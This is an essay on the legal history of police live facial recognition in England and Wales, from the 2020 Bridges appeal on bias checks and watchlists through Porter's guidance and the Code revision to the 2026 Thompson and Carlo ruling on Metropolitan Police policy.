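The Divisional Court had seen "an air of unreality" in the complaint about the public sector equality duty, but the Court of Appeal called it "a serious issue of public concern". Bridges had argued only that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software discriminated, not that it did. The force had made an initial equality assessment in April 2017 and had not carried out another.

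The earlier judges had reasoned that nobody had given the force a specific reason to suspect bias. The Court of Appeal said this got the order wrong, because the duty exists to make public authorities look for problems they might otherwise miss. They must therefore take reasonable steps to find out what they do not yet know. The duty lasts as long as the policy does and, if anything, matters more during a trial.

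South Wales Police relied on a review by one of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell. He had studied 290 alerts from deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 were false.

| Group | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

Edgell classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false alerts as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

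Edgell had data only on people who set off an alert, so his percentages can't show whether the software wrongly flags one group more often than another. The force would also need to know how many people from each group walked past the cameras. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north Europeans. If such people made up 1.5% of the crowds, the software wrongly flagged them about as often as it did everyone else. At 0.5%, it wrongly flagged them about three times as often, and at 6%, only about a quarter as often.

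The higher share of false alerts among women does not prove bias either, though it looks more worrying. If the watchlists contained few women, the software had few correct matches to find among them, so false alerts would make up a larger share of women's alerts. Edgell noted that many of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlists whose generic facial features made them match unusually often. The software's supplier calls such a person a "lamb".

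The judges accepted that the force could not obtain the missing figures, because the system deleted the data of unmatched passers-by to protect their privacy. But there were other ways to check, and the judges said that the software might still have a built-in bias and that somebody needed to test it.

Paul Roberts, an executive at the supplier, had given evidence that the faces used to train the software included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose the exact make-up, which he called commercially sensitive. Bridges' expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias, but acknowledged that he could not say whether this system was biased.

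The judges held, without choosing between the two experts, that the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier. They also held that it had never sought to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The force had obtained Roberts' statement only because Bridges had sued.

An officer checked every alert, but a safeguard at the end of the process does not discharge the duty, which governs how an authority makes its decisions. People also misidentify strangers, so judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence.

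The Court of Appeal noted in its press summary that there was no clear evidence that AFR Locate was biased. But the judges said they hoped every force intending to use the technology would do everything reasonable to check for bias. They quoted the Code's paragraph on validation elsewhere in the judgment but did not rely on it in their ruling on equality.

### The declaration

Bridges had won on three of his five grounds. The parties agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed but disagreed on its wording, and the judges chose the police's version. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) declares that the force's use of live facial recognition on the two dates in Cardiff, "and on an ongoing basis", was not in accordance with the law. It also declares that the force's Data Protection Impact Assessment was deficient and that the force had not complied with the public sector equality duty.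 Each side paid its own costs.

The judges did not order South Wales Police to stop using AFR Locate, and the force said it would not appeal. The force could use the system again once it had corrected the faults the judges identified. Robin Hopkins, a barrister at the same chambers as Porter's counsel, saw "a degree of vindication for both sides" and no obstacle in principle to police use of the technology (*Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*).

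## Porter's reaction and what became of the demands, from August 2020

Porter issued an official statement as Surveillance Camera Commissioner on 11 August 2020, the day of the judgment. He welcomed the findings and praised South Wales Police for working hard to be open and ethical during its trial. He did not believe the judgment was "fatal" to facial recognition. He thought the police should adopt new technology to keep people safe, and that the court had set clear limits for them to work within.

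Porter was much harder on the Home Office. The police had done their best to follow a Code that he had been asking ministers to update for more than five years, and he said the department and the Home Secretary had been "asleep on watch". He wanted them to revise the Code, commission an independent review of the law on overt surveillance, and abandon a plan to merge his post with the Biometrics Commissioner's, but said he was not hopeful.

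He also said the police should not use facial recognition unless they could show it was fair and non-discriminatory. He promised to consider how to amend his own guidance on bias and what more he could do with manufacturers.

In a Surveillance Camera Commissioner blog post on the same day, Porter listed the reports, letters, blogs and interviews in which he had asked for a new Code, and said he had offered to update it himself. He did not mention that the judges had found the same two gaps in his own 2018 guidance. He also wrote that the court had raised concerns about "inherent racial and gender bias" in the algorithms. That went a little further than the judges had gone, since they had seen no clear evidence that AFR Locate was biased.

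Porter said South Wales Police had welcomed the judgment against it, and he thought the force deserved credit for deciding not to appeal.

Big Brother Watch (2020) called the ruling a "huge step forward" and asked for legislation to ban live facial recognition, not just better policies. Liberty (2020), which had backed Bridges, also called for a ban when it responded to Porter's new guidance that December. It called the technology "oppressive by design" and argued that any police use of it would threaten people's rights. But Bridges' lawyers had not argued this in the Court of Appeal, and the judges had not decided it, so Porter's position was closer to the judgment than Liberty's.

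### "Marking your own homework"

In November 2020, Porter gave what was probably his last conference talk as Commissioner, at an online event for the CCTV industry. The trade magazine Professional Security reported that he called the various laws on facial recognition "a basket of confusion" and admitted that he had not understood the legal issues when newspapers first asked him about them in 2017.

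He also said the officer who authorises a deployment should not carry it out, because that would be "akin to marking your own homework". He accepted that separating the roles would create more bureaucracy, but thought it would reassure the public that somebody had checked whether the deployment was necessary and proportionate.

Porter developed the idea in new guidance, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Facing the Camera* (2020), which he released on 3 December to replace the 2018 guidance. He recommended that a senior officer who was not running the operation from day to day should approve the watchlist, the alert threshold and the limits of the deployment, and any later changes to them. He took the model from covert surveillance, where the law already requires an authorising officer. He allowed exceptions in urgent cases and in forces with few staff.

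This was a weaker safeguard than the independent authorisation the Information Commissioner had proposed in 2019, because Porter's approving officer, though not the officer seeking approval, would normally belong to the same force.

### What the new guidance said about watchlists and bias

Porter said in the official announcement, *Surveillance Camera Commissioner releases guidance for police* (2020), that his guidance would help forces use the technology "in accordance with the current legal framework". He was more careful in the guidance itself, where he declined to interpret the Bridges judgment, told forces to consult their own lawyers, and stressed that none of his recommendations was binding.

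Porter only partly answered the question of who could go on a watchlist. He listed as possible subjects people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people at risk, and "persons of specific police interest". This list closely resembles the one in the old South Wales assessment, including the intelligence category that the Court of Appeal had found too subjective. He warned that if officers used the system to gather information about somebody they had no plan to stop and talk to, the surveillance might become covert and need authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. He set no minimum seriousness of offence, but said that the case for using such an intrusive tool had to be strong.

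He was more specific about location, saying that forces should consider whether they had reasonable grounds to believe that the people on the watchlist would be at the planned camera location. This was one of the limits the Court of Appeal had found missing in South Wales. He also told forces not to reuse a watchlist from an earlier operation just because it was convenient.

The guidance was strongest on bias. Porter put equality and ethics ahead of the chapters on the legal framework, and told forces to check their software themselves or have it independently verified. After the supplier in the Bridges case kept details of its training data secret, he advised forces to negotiate access to technical details where necessary, and not to use a supplier's unreasonable intellectual property claims as an excuse for not checking. He said a force that could not meet its equality duty should not use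 the technology. He also asked the Home Office to work with police bodies on a national procurement strategy and a way of testing accuracy.

National police guidance later gave his advice some practical weight. In *Live facial recognition*, written in light of the Bridges appeal, the College of Policing told chief officers to continue to have regard to both *Facing the Camera* and the Code. According to the college's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*, the main rules included targeted deployments based on intelligence, fixed start and end times, and a review of the watchlist images before every deployment.

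### One person for two jobs

Porter lost the argument about his post. The Home Office was already recruiting a single successor to him and the Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, and applications closed the day before the Court of Appeal gave judgment. According to the job description, which Porter quoted in his August blog post, the Home Office was combining the posts because police use of facial recognition raised regulatory issues that concerned both, and because a single commissioner would "simplify the oversight regime" while the government encouraged the police to adopt new technologies.

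Porter replied that 95% of his work had nothing to do with facial recognition, and that the Biometrics Commissioner did not oversee the use of faces. Nobody in policing had complained to either of them about having two commissioners. Each worked three days a week, so one person doing both jobs would have six days of work. He said the Home Office had not consulted him properly either, offering only a 30-minute conversation with someone who knew little about his job.

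The objection about workload is hard to answer. His other main objection is less convincing, because facial recognition is both a biometric technology and a use of surveillance cameras, even if the law made neither commissioner responsible for all of it. The public might reasonably have wanted one person to go to. But the merger by itself did not fill any gap in the law, since the new commissioner inherited the same two sets of functions.

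Fraser Sampson took over both posts on 1 March 2021. The functions remained legally separate, so he published two annual reports. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report January 2020 – March 2021* (2021), he defended the merger by pointing out that Wiles, after leaving office, had spent some time answering MPs' questions about surveillance cameras. This suggests MPs saw the subjects as connected, but it is weak evidence that one person could do both jobs well.

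The government then proposed to go further and move the surveillance camera functions to the Information Commissioner. Porter had opposed such a move while in office. Sampson left the decision to others but warned against treating surveillance only as a data protection issue. He gave the example of someone recording images in a hospital mortuary, which is an appalling intrusion that cannot be reduced to a living person's data rights. The merged post appears to have survived, since a legal commentary of May 2026 refers to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's views on the spread of facial recognition to fixed cameras.

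### A modest revision of the Code

The revised Code Porter had wanted came in 2021, after he had left. The government explained its approach in *Surveillance Camera Code*, a summary of consultation responses last updated in March 2022. The government wanted to update the Code in line with legislation, simplify it, and reflect the Bridges judgment "at a high level", without adding any new burden to the bodies that had to follow it.

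The changes prompted by Bridges went into the twelfth principle, which covers databases used for matching, and applied only to the police. For more detail, the government referred readers to the College of Policing, forces' own policies and the two commissioners' guidance. It rejected suggestions to ban certain technologies. It also rejected suggestions to extend the Code to more organisations, which it said would need separate legislation. It preferred to put much of the extra detail people had asked for into other guidance, because a code based on principles would not date so quickly.

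The Court of Appeal had left the government free to do this, but it meant that each force still had to write much of its own policy on who could be put on a watchlist and where facial recognition could be used. National police guidance could make those policies more alike, but it did not make them uniform.

Sampson was unimpressed by the changes, which he called "modest" in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Response to the Government's Statutory Consultation on the Surveillance Camera Code*. He said that before he submitted his formal response, the Home Office had ruled out changing the Code's structure, its principles or the list of bodies required to have regard to it. He agreed with Porter that the list needed review, and thought the government should at least adopt the Code voluntarily across its own estate.

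He was blunter in his annual report. The government had dismissed most of his formal suggestions as "out of scope" and had rejected even a sentence reminding public bodies of ethical considerations as too burdensome. That sentence seems unlikely to have been much of a burden, particularly in a code that public bodies only had to have regard to.

Sampson did not share all of Porter's views, however. He thought new surveillance technology generally raised questions of data protection rather than a need for laws specific to cameras, and that singling out live facial recognition was unhelpful. He also put less emphasis on the full review of overt surveillance law that Porter had wanted.

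### The Metropolitan Police ruling

The courts considered police facial recognition again in 2026, in a case about the Metropolitan Police. In February 2024, the force's software had matched Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, with an image of his brother. Officers near London Bridge detained and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's facial recognition policy. The police replaced the policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement, so the case went ahead against the new policy only.

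Dan Squires, who had represented Bridges, argued for the claimants that the policy still gave officers too much discretion. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey rejected the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They described the policy as "a long way from Bridges", because it had the criteria that South Wales Police had lacked.

The policy allowed deployments at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in operations to protect major events or infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be at a particular place. The argument was mostly about crime hotspots. To identify them, the police divided London into hexagons 400 metres across and scored each on its recorded crime. An area qualified if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime was rising, was in the top quarter for the local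 police command. Officers could also take "operational experience" into account, which the judges understood to mean the force's collective knowledge and not an individual's hunch.

The policy also limited the watchlist for a crime hotspot to five categories of people. Two were tied to the location, and one of them covered people suspected of the type of offence that made the area a hotspot. The three with no link to the location were suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and certain offenders whom the authorities were managing in the community. Squires objected that the police could therefore look in north-east London for a person who lived and offended in the south-west.

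The judges answered that, so long as a watchlist could locate some people, adding others did not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. That is true of the scanning, since the cameras process every face regardless. But each extra name is another person the software could mistake a passer-by for, so a longer list is likely to produce more false alerts unless the police raise the threshold. Thompson was mistaken for his brother in this way, though it may well have been proper to list his brother. The judgment is also more permissive than Porter's guidance, in which he asked for reasonable grounds to expect the people on a list to be nearby.

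The claimants' expert, Martin Utley of University College London, calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, and a further calculation gave 62%. The judges found these figures "unenlightening" because the issue was whether rules controlled the power, not how much of London it covered. They added that an officer had to find every deployment proportionate, and that the policy made this finding less likely the more people a deployment affected.

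Both points Porter's barrister had won in 2020 now helped the police. The judges repeated that a force's local policies could provide an adequate legal framework. They also declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent cameras, such as those recently installed in Croydon, because the Court of Appeal had refused to rule on hypothetical future uses.

### What the 2026 case left undecided

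The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues pointed out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks* that the ruling therefore settled less than the headlines suggested.

The judges could not decide whether the force had used the same watchlist in two places, because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. The force's lists in 2023 and 2024 held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, compared with 919 at Queen Street in 2017. Two of these later lists were exactly the same size, which the judges thought was not easily explained as coincidence. Reusing a list for convenience would have gone against Porter's advice.

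On bias, the Metropolitan Police had at least obtained the kind of independent testing that Porter recommended, by commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to study its software in 2023. According to the force's evidence, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between the groups it tested. But Oswald and colleagues noted that this result applied at a threshold of 0.6 and that lower settings introduced racial bias. The choice of threshold therefore affects fairness as well as accuracy, which supports Porter's recommendation that a senior officer outside the operation should approve it. Nobody in the case challenged the study or directed the judges to its text.

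False alerts had become much rarer than South Wales Police's old limit of one in 1,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police recorded one for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024. Even at that rate, a force that scans millions of people will wrongly flag dozens of them.

Thompson said he intended to appeal, according to Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026), and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal in its *Facial recognition fight*.

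### The law and the spread of the technology in 2026

Porter had demanded an independent review of the law. The closest thing to it was a Home Office consultation on police use of biometrics, which closed in February 2026, five and a half years after his statement. The department was consulting on its own reforms rather than asking an independent reviewer to examine the law. Page expected the Metropolitan Police's victory to influence any new law in favour of wider use.

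Oswald and colleagues called for an independent regulator "with teeth" that could intervene in how forces used the technology as well as review their policies. Porter had never asked for such powers over the police.

Meanwhile, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised record investment to make live facial recognition available to every force in England and Wales, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes High Court ruling on Live Facial Recognition in London*.

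In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police announced plans to put live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Soho and the West End by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). During a six-month trial of such cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests. Parliament had still not passed a law specifically on police use of the technology, and Big Brother Watch urged the force to stop until Parliament did.
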